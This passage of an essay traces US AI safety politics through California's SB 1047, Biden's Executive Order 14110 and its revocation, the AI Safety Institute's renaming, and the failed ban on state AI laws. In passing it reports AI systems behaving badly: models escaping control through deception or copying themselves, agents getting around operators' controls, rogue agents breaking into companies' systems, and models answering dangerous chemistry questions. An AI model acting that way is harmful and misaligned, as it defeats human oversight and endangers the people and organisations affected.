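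FastDemocracy's history of the bill, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, lists ten amended versions between March and August. The early versions were more demanding than the final bill, which no longer required developers to consider whether they could make a "positive safety determination". The law firm Foley & Lardner's summary, *California proposes the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems*, describes this as a reasonable belief that a model neither had a hazardous capability nor came close to having one, after allowing for a margin of safety and later modifications.

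The August amendments addressed many of the industry's complaints. Wiener dropped the Frontier Model Division, a proposed new regulator, and left a nine-member board inside an existing agency to approve rules and guidance. Company officers would no longer risk prosecution for perjury over their safety statements. Developers would have to take "reasonable care", a familiar standard in negligence law, instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe. Wiener also added the $10 million minimum for fine-tuning and removed the attorney general's power to seek fines before there was harm or an imminent threat.

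That last change was the largest concession. Under the earlier version, the state could have fined a company for a careless safety plan even if nothing had gone wrong. Under the final version, it could still seek a court order, but in most cases it could seek a fine only after a disaster or a near miss. For harms on the scale the bill described, a fine of $10 million would have added little to the damages a company might owe anyway. The duties to publish a plan and submit to audits probably mattered more than the penalties.

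### The supporters

In California, outside groups can formally sponsor a bill. SB 1047 had three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of a San Francisco research nonprofit; Encode Justice, a youth group that campaigns on AI; and Economic Security California Action, a progressive group concerned with corporate power. Open Philanthropy had funded the nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, so opponents could label the bill effective altruist from the start. They also pointed out that the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, had co-founded a company that sold AI safety services, though he gave up his stake in July.

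Wiener called the bill a "commonsense measure" that would write into law commitments the large AI companies had already made, according to ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, endorsed it because they thought companies would not keep voluntary promises under competitive pressure. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies also supported it, though some of those companies were lobbying against it.

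Anthropic's position changed as the bill was amended. In July the company said it would support the bill only with amendments, chiefly to remove enforcement before harm occurred and to have courts consider the quality of a company's safety plan when judging its conduct. Wiener accepted some of these requests. On August 21 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs, but that the company was not certain of this and still had concerns. Anthropic already published a safety policy, so the bill would have burdened it less than a competitor without one. But it would still have had to obey the law, and it had asked for weaker enforcement than the sponsors wanted.

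Elon Musk endorsed the bill more plainly on August 26. He said that the decision was tough and would upset some people, but that California should probably pass the bill. He said he had long favored regulating AI like any other technology that could endanger the public. His company xAI was training models large enough to fall under the bill. Musk had endorsed Donald Trump for president six weeks earlier.

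### The opponents

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz ran the most energetic campaign against the bill. Its partners argued that the state should punish harmful uses of AI and not regulate the underlying models, since a developer cannot foresee everything that others will do with a general tool. They expected the bill to discourage companies from releasing open models, which start-ups and universities rely on because they cannot afford to train their own. Y Combinator, the start-up investor, organized a letter in which founders raised similar concerns. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose start-up had funding from Andreessen Horowitz, argued against the bill on behalf of academic researchers.

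This argument was better than the claim that the bill would fine small companies. Few small companies spend $100 million on a training run, but many build on models from companies that do. If Meta had stopped publishing its best models for fear of liability, those businesses would have been hurt even if they had not broken the law. It is hard to say whether Meta would have done so. The bill excused harm that a model had not materially enabled, but nobody knew how courts would interpret those words.

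Meta and Google opposed the bill, with Meta warning about damage to open models and conflicting state rules. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener on August 21 that the law could slow progress and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California, and that the federal government should set rules for risks to national security. Wiener replied that the bill applied to all companies doing business in California, wherever they had their headquarters, so leaving the state would not exempt them. He said he would prefer a federal law but doubted Congress would pass one. A year earlier, OpenAI's chief executive had asked Congress for licensing. Companies that had called for regulation in general were now opposing a specific bill, though a single national law would be simpler for them to follow than 50 state laws.

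The most prominent political opponents were Democrats from the Bay Area. Zoe Lofgren wrote that the bill concentrated on hypothetical existential risks and neglected harms people could already see, such as discrimination and disinformation. She also thought the science of testing models was too immature for the law to depend on. Eight months earlier, she had signed the House Science Committee's letter to NIST, which raised similar doubts. On August 15, she and seven other California Democrats in the House, including Ro Khanna, whose district covers part of Silicon Valley, asked Newsom to veto the bill if it reached him. Khanna feared it would hurt small businesses and entrepreneurs. The next day Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, whose seat in Congress Wiener later ran for, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed".

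These Democrats represented areas where AI companies had offices and many employees. That gave them a reason to listen to the industry, but it does not explain everything they said. Lofgren's argument about present harms came from the ethics critics, who distrusted the same companies.

### The floor votes

The bill met almost no opposition in the Senate. Three committees approved it 9–0, 11–0 and 5–0, and the full Senate passed it 32–1 on May 21, according to FastDemocracy. Opposition grew in the Assembly, where committees voted 8–0 in June, 9–1 in early July and 11–3 in August.

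The California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024) lists the members on each side of the final vote on August 28, which was 48–16. The journal does not print their parties, but adding them gives this breakdown:

| Party | Yes | No | Not voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 46 | 7 | 9 |
| Republicans | 2 | 9 | 6 |

A California bill needs a majority of all the seats in a chamber, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. Fifteen of the 17 Republicans and 16 of the 62 Democrats did not vote for SB 1047, although two of those Democrats were absent because of illness. Evan Low, a Democrat whose district was in Silicon Valley, voted no. The two Republicans who voted yes were Devon Mathis and Marie Waldron.

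The parties clearly differed, but less completely than they did that day on SB 1337, an elections bill that all 17 Republicans and no Democrats voted against. SB 942, which required large AI companies to help people detect AI-generated content, passed 73–0, with 15 Republicans in favor. Assembly Republicans were therefore willing to regulate AI companies through a disclosure requirement. Jacobson and colleagues had found the same pattern in other states.

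The Senate approved the Assembly's amendments on August 29 by 30–9. It then had 31 Democrats and 9 Republicans, according to Plural Policy's breakdown of another vote, so the vote may have split almost exactly along party lines. In May, at most one Republican senator voted against the bill. Opposition grew over the summer even as Wiener weakened the text, which suggests that legislators were responding more to the campaign against the bill than to its provisions. Some Republicans may also have disliked the bill in May but not voted.

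### Newsom's veto

In his veto message of September 29, Newsom noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. His main objection was that the bill regulated only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, without considering whether the system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.

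Newsom rejected several of the opponents' other arguments. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and wrote that developers must adopt safety protocols and that bad actors should face severe consequences. He disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve or thought California had no role in national security risks. He wrote that a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress did nothing, but that it had to rest on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. He pointed to work by the federal AI Safety Institute and his own agencies, and to more than a dozen narrower AI bills he had signed that month.

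The objection about smaller models had some merit, especially because falling prices would have put increasingly powerful models below the $100 million threshold. But lowering or removing the threshold would have covered the start-ups that other opponents said they were protecting. The point about high-risk settings applies better to a model that screens job applicants than to one that could help someone make a pathogen, because the danger of the second comes from its capabilities and the user chooses the setting. Newsom did not propose a different threshold. He asked Li and two other experts to help the state develop guardrails, and the following year he signed SB 53, a lighter bill by Wiener.

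Wiener called the veto "a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations". Many supporters blamed lobbying. Newsom heard from the industry and from Pelosi, but it is not clear from his veto message how much weight he gave them. An override required two-thirds of each chamber. Democrats held more than enough seats to do that without Republican votes, but the bill had received 48 votes in the Assembly, six short of two-thirds, and the legislature never took up an override.

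### The rival polls

Both sides commissioned polls and got opposite results by describing the bill differently. The AI Policy Institute, which favors regulation, found that 59 percent of Californians supported it in July and 70 percent in late August, when 13 percent opposed it. The institute asked about a law that would require companies developing advanced AI to conduct safety tests, and would make them liable for catastrophic harm caused by their models if they had not taken appropriate precautions.

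A poll by the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found 28 percent in favor and 46 percent against. The Chamber told respondents that the bill would create a new state agency to decide how companies could develop AI, and that small start-ups might pay tens of millions of dollars in fines if they did not follow orders from "state bureaucrats". It added that some people thought such rules would drive companies, investment and jobs out of California. The question did not mention safety tests or catastrophes.

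The Chamber's wording was worse because part of it was wrong. A first fine of $20 million would have required a model that cost $200 million in computing power to train, more than a small start-up could afford. The institute's description was accurate but mentioned only the parts that almost nobody would object to. It left out the cost of compliance and the risk to open models, and it didn't explain what "appropriate precautions" were.

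Few voters would have had an opinion about training thresholds before a pollster called, so both polls mostly measured reactions to a short description. The institute's figures are reasonable evidence that Californians liked the idea of safety tests, but weak evidence that support would have survived an expensive campaign against the bill. Neither question mentioned which party had proposed it, so the results also cannot show whether a party cue would have changed voters' minds, as the words "Common Core" did in Louisiana.

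### Did the bill polarize AI safety?

There is a serious case that SB 1047 contributed to the partisan coding of AI safety. All four legislators listed as its sponsors were Democrats, so LegiScan's *Bill Texts* labels it a "Partisan Bill". Many conservatives already disliked the bill's author, Scott Wiener, for his laws on transgender issues. A safety law from San Francisco that would bind companies across the country was also an easy target for Republicans. Both chambers divided more sharply by party in August than in their earlier votes.

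But party division did not defeat the bill. It passed with Democratic votes, and Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed it after members of his own party asked him to. He could still have given every reason in his veto message if all the Republicans in the legislature had supported the bill. Positions on the bill did not follow national party loyalties either. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the firm that led the opposition, endorsed Trump in July 2024, as did Musk. In August, Musk supported the bill, while Andreessen and Horowitz opposed it, as Pelosi did. The bill's passage also cannot have started the Republican Party's move against federal AI rules, because the party's July platform had already promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI before either chamber's final vote.

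SB 1047 helped harden the factions. Until 2024 the accelerationists had mostly written essays and argued online. The bill gave them something specific to defeat, and investors, start-up founders, large companies and sympathetic academics worked against it together for several months. They also saw how close one state had come to setting rules for the whole industry, which made a federal law to block state rules more attractive. Some of the same people later funded Leading the Future, the super PAC that attacked Alex Bores. This overlap does not prove that the California fight led to the super PAC, since by 2025 they had plenty of other reasons to spend money on politics. But they had just seen prominent Democrats help defeat an AI safety bill in a state that Democrats controlled, which was a good reason to back candidates from both parties.

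## The Biden executive order and its revocation

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers of the largest AI models to report to the federal government on the models' safety. Donald Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, but his officials kept much of the work the order had started, some of it under other names. Even so, some safety advocates believe their cause became partisan because Biden adopted it.

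### What the order did about safety

Most of the safety duties concerned "dual-use foundation models", which the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defines as large, general-purpose models that could seriously endanger national security, the economy or public health. Biden gave three examples of the danger: a model might help non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automate hacking against a wide range of targets, or escape human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards.

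Companies that were building such models, or planned to, had to describe their training runs and how they protected them from attack. They also had to report who held the models' weights and how they kept the weights secure. They had to share the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, and explain what they had done in response. Until NIST wrote guidance for these tests, companies had to report any they had already run on dangers including biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, and a model's ability to copy itself.

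Biden set temporary thresholds and let the Commerce Department change them. The order covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. SB 1047 later used the same number but added a $100 million cost test. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report the clusters' location and total computing power. Running at its theoretical maximum speed, a cluster of that size would reach the threshold for a general model in about 12 days. At a more realistic 40 percent of that speed, it would take 29 days.

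These duties were much lighter than those in SB 1047. A developer could have told the government that its model made biological weapons easier to build and still released the model. The order's defenders thought reporting would still help, because officials would learn about dangerous capabilities early and companies would want to fix problems before having to report them.

The order had separate provisions for biosecurity. Someone who uses AI to design a pathogen still has to obtain the genetic material, which many laboratories order from commercial suppliers. Biden asked the White House science office for a framework under which suppliers would screen orders and customers. Federal agencies that funded life-sciences research would then require their grantees to buy only from suppliers that followed it. This gave suppliers a strong reason to comply, but it did not bind those whose customers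 had no federal funding.

Biden also asked for rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models, and for a public consultation on the risks and benefits of open models.

The Department of Commerce (2023) announced the AI Safety Institute separately, in the same week as the order. The institute, inside NIST, would evaluate the most advanced models and support the department's work under the order. It would also develop standards for testing models and authenticating AI-generated content, and work with similar institutes abroad. Because the institute did not depend on the order alone, revoking the order would not automatically close it.

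### Equity, labor and civil rights

Section 4, on safety and security, took up about 8 of the order's 36 pages in the Federal Register. Other sections covered labor and civil rights, the subjects Republicans would attack most, as well as immigration, competition, consumer protection, privacy and the government's use of AI.

The section on workers called for a report on AI's effects on the labor market and for principles employers could follow to protect their employees' well-being. Biden also wanted guidance making clear that companies monitoring workers with AI must still pay them for all the hours they work.

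The order's civil rights section directed the attorney general to report on AI in sentencing, parole and predictive policing. It told other departments to write guidance on algorithms that screen tenants, discrimination in hiring by federal contractors, and automated decisions about public benefits. Biden also tied the whole order to his wider program on race, writing that AI policy must be consistent with "advancing equity and civil rights" and citing an earlier order of his on racial equity.

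Addressing both kinds of harm in one order made sense because it gave something to both the ethics critics and the safety advocates, who were competing for Washington's attention. But in the terms Jacobson and colleagues use for state bills, Biden had put a new subject with few partisan associations into the same document as older subjects on which the parties had disagreed for decades. A Republican who wanted AI models tested for biological weapons risks could not endorse the order without seeming to endorse its provisions on race, policing and labor.

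### The legal and economic objections

The reporting duties rested on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that presidents mostly use to put military orders ahead of civilian ones or to expand the supply of goods needed in an emergency. Critics argued that Congress had passed the law to secure production, and that Biden was stretching it to supervise a civilian product that was in no danger of running short. The justification given in the order was that the reports were meant to "ensure and verify the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for national defense.

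The Defense Production Act lets the government collect information from industry, so a duty to report had a better legal basis than a ban or a license. But the critics were right that "availability" was an odd description of the duty's purpose, since few people worried about a shortage of AI. No court ruled on the question before Trump revoked the order.

The economic objection was that the order would slow American companies down. According to the Washington Examiner, critics called it too stringent and warned that the United States could lose its lead over rivals such as China. The reports themselves would have cost a company little compared with a training run on that scale. The objection was stronger as a prediction, because a company could reasonably expect the reports to lead to further rules. Biden had asked for recommendations on "regulating or overseeing" the training and release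 of dangerous models, and had told officials to take steps toward making safety guidelines mandatory for critical infrastructure.

Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst at the free-market R Street Institute, objected more to the process. In the institute's *Trump pledges to ax Biden's AI executive order*, he argued that Biden should have worked with Congress first, and that the order "quickly politicized this issue" and derailed growing bipartisan momentum there. The institute's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters* quotes him calling the Republican platform an unsurprising backlash against lawmaking "by executive decree".

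Biden's defenders could answer that Congress had not passed an AI safety law before the order and showed little sign of passing one. Members of the two parties also still worked together after the order. In early 2024 the House created a bipartisan task force on AI, which published recommendations later that year. Thierer's argument would be more persuasive if he could point to a bill that had Republican votes before October 2023 and lost them afterward.

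### The Republican promise of repeal

At a rally in late 2023, within about two months of Biden signing the order, Trump promised to repeal it and to ban the use of AI to censor Americans' speech, according to Defense One (2024).

The Republican Party (2024) repeated the promise in its platform that July. The party called the order "dangerous" and said it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas on the development of this technology". Republicans would instead support AI "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". The two-sentence passage came directly after one on cryptocurrency, in a chapter on the economy, and the twenty promises at the front of the document did not mention AI.

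The platform did not mention catastrophic risk, red-teaming or biological weapons. "Radical Leftwing ideas" describes the order's section on equity far better than its section on weapons, but Republicans promised to repeal the whole order rather than keep the security provisions and remove the rest. Voters who knew nothing else about AI policy would have received a clear party cue that Biden's approach was left-wing and that Republicans opposed it.

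### January 2025

The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, including his AI order. It listed the AI order between one about ending COVID-19 vaccination requirements and one imposing sanctions over violence in the West Bank. Trump explained the revocations by attacking diversity programs, open borders and "climate extremism", and did not mention AI. He also revoked the racial equity order that Biden had cited in the AI order.

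Three days later Trump signed a replacement, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". The order (Federal Register, 2025) sets a policy of sustaining American "dominance" in AI and calls for systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Trump asked his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. He gave his staff 60 days to revise Biden's rules for agencies' own use of AI and 180 days to write an action plan.

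The review mattered because Biden's deadlines had mostly passed. Agencies had already written their reports and guidance, and revoking the order could not undo that work. Defense One had noted one result that was especially hard to undo, a final rule on discrimination by AI in health programs. Such a regulation rests on a statute, so an agency normally has to repeal it through a separate public process. The reporting duties were easier to undo because the Commerce Department had proposed a rule in September 2024 to make them regular and permanent, but had not finished it when Biden left office.

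### Vance's speech in Paris and the AI Action Plan

On February 11, 2025, Vice President Vance said at an international summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He said that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He thought governments should ask whether safety rules requested by large established companies would benefit the public or the companies. He also said that American AI must be free of ideological bias and promised that the administration would look after workers. The United States then declined to sign the summit's declaration.

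The speech became the best-known evidence that the administration was hostile to AI safety. Vance said that safety concerns would not disappear altogether, but he presented them as a distraction from something more important. His warning about large companies was a version of the bootlegger argument that Andreessen had made in 2023, and some left-wing critics of the industry shared it.

The White House published the AI Action Plan on July 23. Most of its more than 90 recommendations aimed to speed up AI by removing regulations, building data centers and exporting American technology. It also called on NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guide to managing AI risk. But the plan also proposed a good deal of safety policy, including research on how to understand and control AI systems, government evaluations of frontier models for national security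 risks, and a requirement that suppliers to federally funded laboratories screen DNA orders. Biden had asked for similar evaluations and screening in 2023, and the plan kept much of his biosecurity policy while dropping the language of equity.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he said that "censorship and regulations" had been used "under the guise of national security" and that these standards would no longer limit innovators.

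The center's duties changed less than his complaint suggested. CAISI would stay inside NIST, sign voluntary agreements with developers, and test models for national security risks, with a focus on cyberattacks, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The institute had done similar work. CAISI would also examine foreign AI systems for hidden vulnerabilities and resist "burdensome" regulation of American companies by foreign governments. The statement left out the old institute's work on authenticating AI content. It also limited the tests to "demonstrable" risks, which could exclude loss of control, because the evidence for that danger in 2025 was still mostly arguments and laboratory experiments.

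Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie reports in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carson wanted Congress to fund the center, so he had a reason to stress continuity. Carvao (2025), writing for the Harvard Kennedy School, argued that the new name marked a shift in priorities from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and global competition.

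The center's later work mostly supports Carson. In February 2025, a few weeks after Trump took office, the institute announced a partnership with the company Scale AI to develop tests, which continued through the institute's change of name. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes the first result, a set of 600 questions published in October 2026 that measures how much a model could help someone with dangerous chemistry. Scale tested about 30 frontier models and found that they often recognized that a question could serve a harmful purpose but answered it anyway.

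The center also returned to the problem of loss of control. In October 2026 it published voluntary practices with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency for cases where AI agents act without instruction and get around their operators' controls. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that NIST said the practices carried out a recommendation in the AI Action Plan. By then the center had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump ordered agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

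Carvao's concern about accountability also proved justified. In November 2026, the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* found that the center had stopped publishing its reports on how safely some AI systems performed. The center had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and no permanent leader. One director lost the job within days of being hired, and his replacement resigned after a few months. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) carried the AP's account that officials at the center had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared that political appointees would soften the center's findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to Trump might bring the center more attention and money.

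CAISI could lose much of its public value if its managers stopped publishing or its experts left, even if no president revoked anything. Proposals to put the center into statute were partly meant to protect it from such changes.

### What ended and what continued

| Policy under Biden | What happened under Trump |
|---|---|
| Mandatory reports on large training runs, model security and red-team results | Ended in January 2025 |
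| Mandatory reports on large computing clusters | Ended in January 2025 |
| Program on equity and civil rights | Ended, though some regulations needed separate repeal |
| Rules for federal agencies' own use of AI | Replaced in April 2025 by lighter rules that kept testing for high-impact uses |
| Screening of DNA orders | Trump ordered a revision in May 2025, and the AI Action Plan supported mandatory screening |
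| AI Safety Institute | Continued as CAISI, then CAISSI |
| Voluntary tests of frontier models | Continued, with more emphasis on national security |

The largest loss for safety policy was the reporting requirement, the only part of the order that compelled frontier developers to tell the government about dangerous capabilities. Trump did not replace it with another requirement.

In 2026 Trump began to build a voluntary system. In May, after previews of Anthropic's Mythos model had raised fears about hacking, officials considered requiring companies to get government clearance before releasing some frontier models. This would have been much stricter than anything in Biden's order. According to the National Law Review, Trump's economic adviser Kevin Hassett compared the idea to the Food and Drug Administration's review of new medicines.

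Trump chose a weaker version. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that the order he signed in June set up classified tests of models' hacking abilities. If a model passes a secret threshold, the government asks a participating developer for access for up to 30 days before the developer releases the model to selected "trusted partners". The article objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch mistakes. Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026) reported that the White House finished its testing framework in August, weeks after rogue AI agents broke into companies' systems. A month later, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) noted that the public still could not read the framework.

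Biden's order was compulsory and covered more dangers than Trump's, but it relied on companies' own reports. Trump's order lets the government examine some models itself, though developers can decline to take part and outsiders have little way to tell how well the system works.

### Why Trump revoked the order

New presidents often cancel their predecessors' orders, so the revocation alone reveals little about Trump's view of AI safety. Biden had canceled several of Trump's orders on regulation on his own first day in 2021. Trump canceled 78 orders and memoranda in his first round, by his own count in the Federal Register's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which began a second round that March.

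Sixty-seven of those 78 were executive orders. Biden issued 162 executive orders, numbered 13985 to 14146, so Trump revoked 41 percent of them on his first day. If special hostility to AI safety would have made revocation certain, and this order otherwise had the same 41 percent chance as any other, revocation would be about 2.4 times as likely with the hostility as without it. That is only weak evidence of such hostility. The true ratio is probably lower, because Biden's total includes routine orders, such as annual pay adjustments, that a successor has little reason to cancel. A large and disputed domestic policy was therefore more likely than the average order to be revoked anyway.

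Routine turnover and hostility to Biden would both produce a long list, so the base rate cannot show how much each contributed. Trump and his party clearly disliked the order partly because it was Biden's, since the party platform named him when attacking it. But Trump did not cancel everything Biden had done on AI. Six days before leaving office, Biden had signed an order to speed up the building of AI data centers, and Trump left it in force until July, when he replaced it with his own order on the subject. He also kept the AI Safety Institute's staff and most of its work.

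Earlier AI orders had survived a change of party, which counts against the view that the revocation was merely routine. Trump signed an order on the government's own use of AI in December 2020, and Biden left it in place. Digital Watch's *US president issues executive order on trustworthy AI in federal government* lists the order's principles, including that AI should be accurate, reliable, safe and secure. Trump had therefore endorsed AI safety, at least for government software, before Biden took it up.

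Trump's officials opposed mandatory duties on companies and anything connected with equity, and Biden's order contained both. They were willing to keep safety work that was voluntary and that they could describe as national security. This account is simpler and fits the record better than hostility to safety as such, which is the weakest of the explanations. Vance's speech and the removal of "safety" from the institute's name support the hostility explanation, but the same administration tested models for biological and chemical dangers, proposed research on controlling AI, and briefly considered a licensing system.

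### Did Biden's support create Republican opposition?

Safety advocates disagree about whether they made a mistake in 2023. Some argue that they took technical proposals to whichever party was in power, and that Biden's adopting them was alone enough to turn Republicans against a previously neutral subject. Others think Republicans oppose Biden's policies only weakly and would accept the same ideas from another source.

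The timing gives the first group's view some support. Republican leaders had no party position on frontier models before October 2023, and within weeks of the order, Trump promised to repeal it. The order was also an easy target because it had no Republican co-sponsors who would have had to defend it. A bipartisan bill would have been harder to call left-wing.

The order does not by itself explain Republican opposition to AI regulation. The survey by Jacobson and colleagues found that Republican state legislators were already wary of formal regulation in 2021. Andreessen and other investors were also campaigning against AI rules before Biden signed the order, and would have opposed binding duties from any president. The order's provisions on race and labor would have annoyed Republicans whatever Biden had said about biological weapons.

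Republicans also did not reject AI safety as soon as Biden endorsed it. Six weeks after the order, three of them signed the House Science Committee's letter, which did not oppose the new institute. In May 2024, at most one Republican voted against SB 1047 in its first California Senate vote, though the bill was stricter than Biden's order. If Biden's support had been enough to turn Republicans against AI safety, those senators should have been among the first to object, since the bill also came from a Democrat.

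## The attempt to block state AI laws

After Trump revoked Biden's order, most of the binding rules on AI in the United States were state laws. In May 2025, Republican leaders in Washington and much of the AI industry began pushing Congress to override them, but by December 2026 it had not done so. Nearly all Democrats were opposed, and Republicans were too divided to pass an override alone.

### A ten-year ban in the budget bill

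On May 11, 2025, Republican staff on the House Energy and Commerce Committee published their part of Trump's tax and spending bill. IAPP's *House commerce committee floats 10 year moratorium on state level AI enforcement* quotes the passage on AI, which would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems". The ban included AI laws already in force, but general laws, such as those against fraud, would still have applied to AI companies. The bill put no federal rules in place of the blocked laws.

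Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who had criticized Biden for acting without Congress, first proposed the moratorium in 2024. It became the top priority of large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025).

Supporters based their case on the fact that an AI model is the same product in every state. Sam Altman told Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican chairing the Senate Commerce Committee, that he could hardly imagine complying with 50 sets of rules. Bernie Moreno, a Republican senator from Ohio, told the Associated Press, in a story carried by Fortune (2025), that this is why the Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce. Cruz argued in a one-page summary, quoted in MLex's *US Senator Cruz issues latest text of budget bill with state AI* (2025), that no single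 state should set AI rules for the whole country. California had nearly done so with SB 1047.

The number of state bills also worried companies. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 AI bills introduced in the states in 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Only 131, about one in nine, became law. The association also estimated that preemption would save the federal government $600 billion through 2035, but nearly all of that was extra tax revenue it expected from faster adoption of AI.

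The House passed the whole bill by 215 to 214, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision*. The vote is poor evidence that 215 members wanted the ban. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, voted for the bill but later said she hadn't known the ban was in it and would otherwise have voted no. A no vote from her would have defeated the bill.

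### The tie to broadband money

Republicans were using budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill by a simple majority instead of the 60 votes most bills need. The Senate's Byrd rule keeps provisions that are not really about the budget out of reconciliation bills. A plain ban on state AI laws would probably have broken that rule, so Cruz turned the ban into a condition for receiving federal money.

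Cruz first proposed to bar states that regulated AI from a $42 billion program for building broadband networks, known as BEAD, according to Insurance Journal (2025). The Senate parliamentarian, who interprets the chamber's rules, accepted the provision after Cruz's committee specified that it did not apply to the full $42 billion, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. The revised provision covered $500 million in new money for AI infrastructure.

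On paper, this was much weaker than the House ban. Divided equally, $500 million comes to $10 million a state, which California could easily have given up to keep its laws. But opponents warned that the wording still put the full $42 billion at risk. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) concludes that tying the measure to broadband funding "backfired". Some Republican senators who might have accepted limits on state AI laws did not want to endanger popular internet grants.

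### The agreement between Blackburn and Cruz

Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was the ban's most prominent Republican critic in the Senate. Her state had passed the ELVIS Act, which protects musicians from AI copies of their voices, and she had spent years trying to pass a federal law on children's safety online. On June 29, she and Cruz agreed on a compromise. The ban would last five years, and states could still enforce laws on child safety, sexual abuse material, and a person's name, voice or likeness, as long as those laws put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI.

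That last condition drew criticism within hours. Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, pointed out that nearly all the burden of the ELVIS Act falls on AI companies, because the act is about AI. A court could easily call that disproportionate, and Tennessee would then lose the law Blackburn was trying to save. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who supported the moratorium, thought the new wording made such laws safer. Both readings were possible, and settling the question would have taken years of lawsuits.

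Blackburn withdrew from the deal on Monday night. In a statement quoted in Axios' *Blackburn AI pause deal off* (2025), she said that the provision could let large technology companies keep exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives". She added that Congress should not block state laws until it had passed its own laws on children's safety and privacy. She and Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, proposed removing the provision.

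### How the vote came to be 99 to 1

If every Democrat voted to remove the ban, four Republicans had to join them, because three would have made the vote 50 to 50 and an amendment fails on a tie. According to *AI moratorium stripped from BBB*, the reporter Diego Areas Munhoz counted three likely Republican defectors hours before the vote. Mike Davis, a conservative activist campaigning against the ban, replied that there were more.

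Davis was right, and support for the ban collapsed. Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) reports that Cruz offered to accept the amendment by voice vote, which would have left no record of individual positions, but Blackburn asked for a recorded vote. Shortly after 4 a.m. on July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision, with Cruz in the majority. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, a Republican who opposed Trump's whole bill, cast the only vote against removing it.

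The result overstates how far senators agreed. Once the ban was certain to fail, its supporters gained nothing by going on record for it, and doing so would have given future opponents an easy attack. The vote shows that Cruz could not hold 50 votes for that text that night, but not how many of the 52 Republicans who voted to remove it objected to preemption, how many objected only to the wording or the broadband condition, and how many had simply given up. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) reports Cruz's claim that the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had stayed with it. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the count of three defectors suggests that the outcome had been close.

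Republican senators also had no clear party cue to follow, so they could vote either way without defying Trump. Cruz said Trump had privately called the compromise "terrific". Davis said he had texted Trump and advised him to stay neutral. Trump said nothing specific about the ban in public, according to Axios' *What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy* (2025), and after the vote the White House said he fully supported the bill without it.

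### The Republican split

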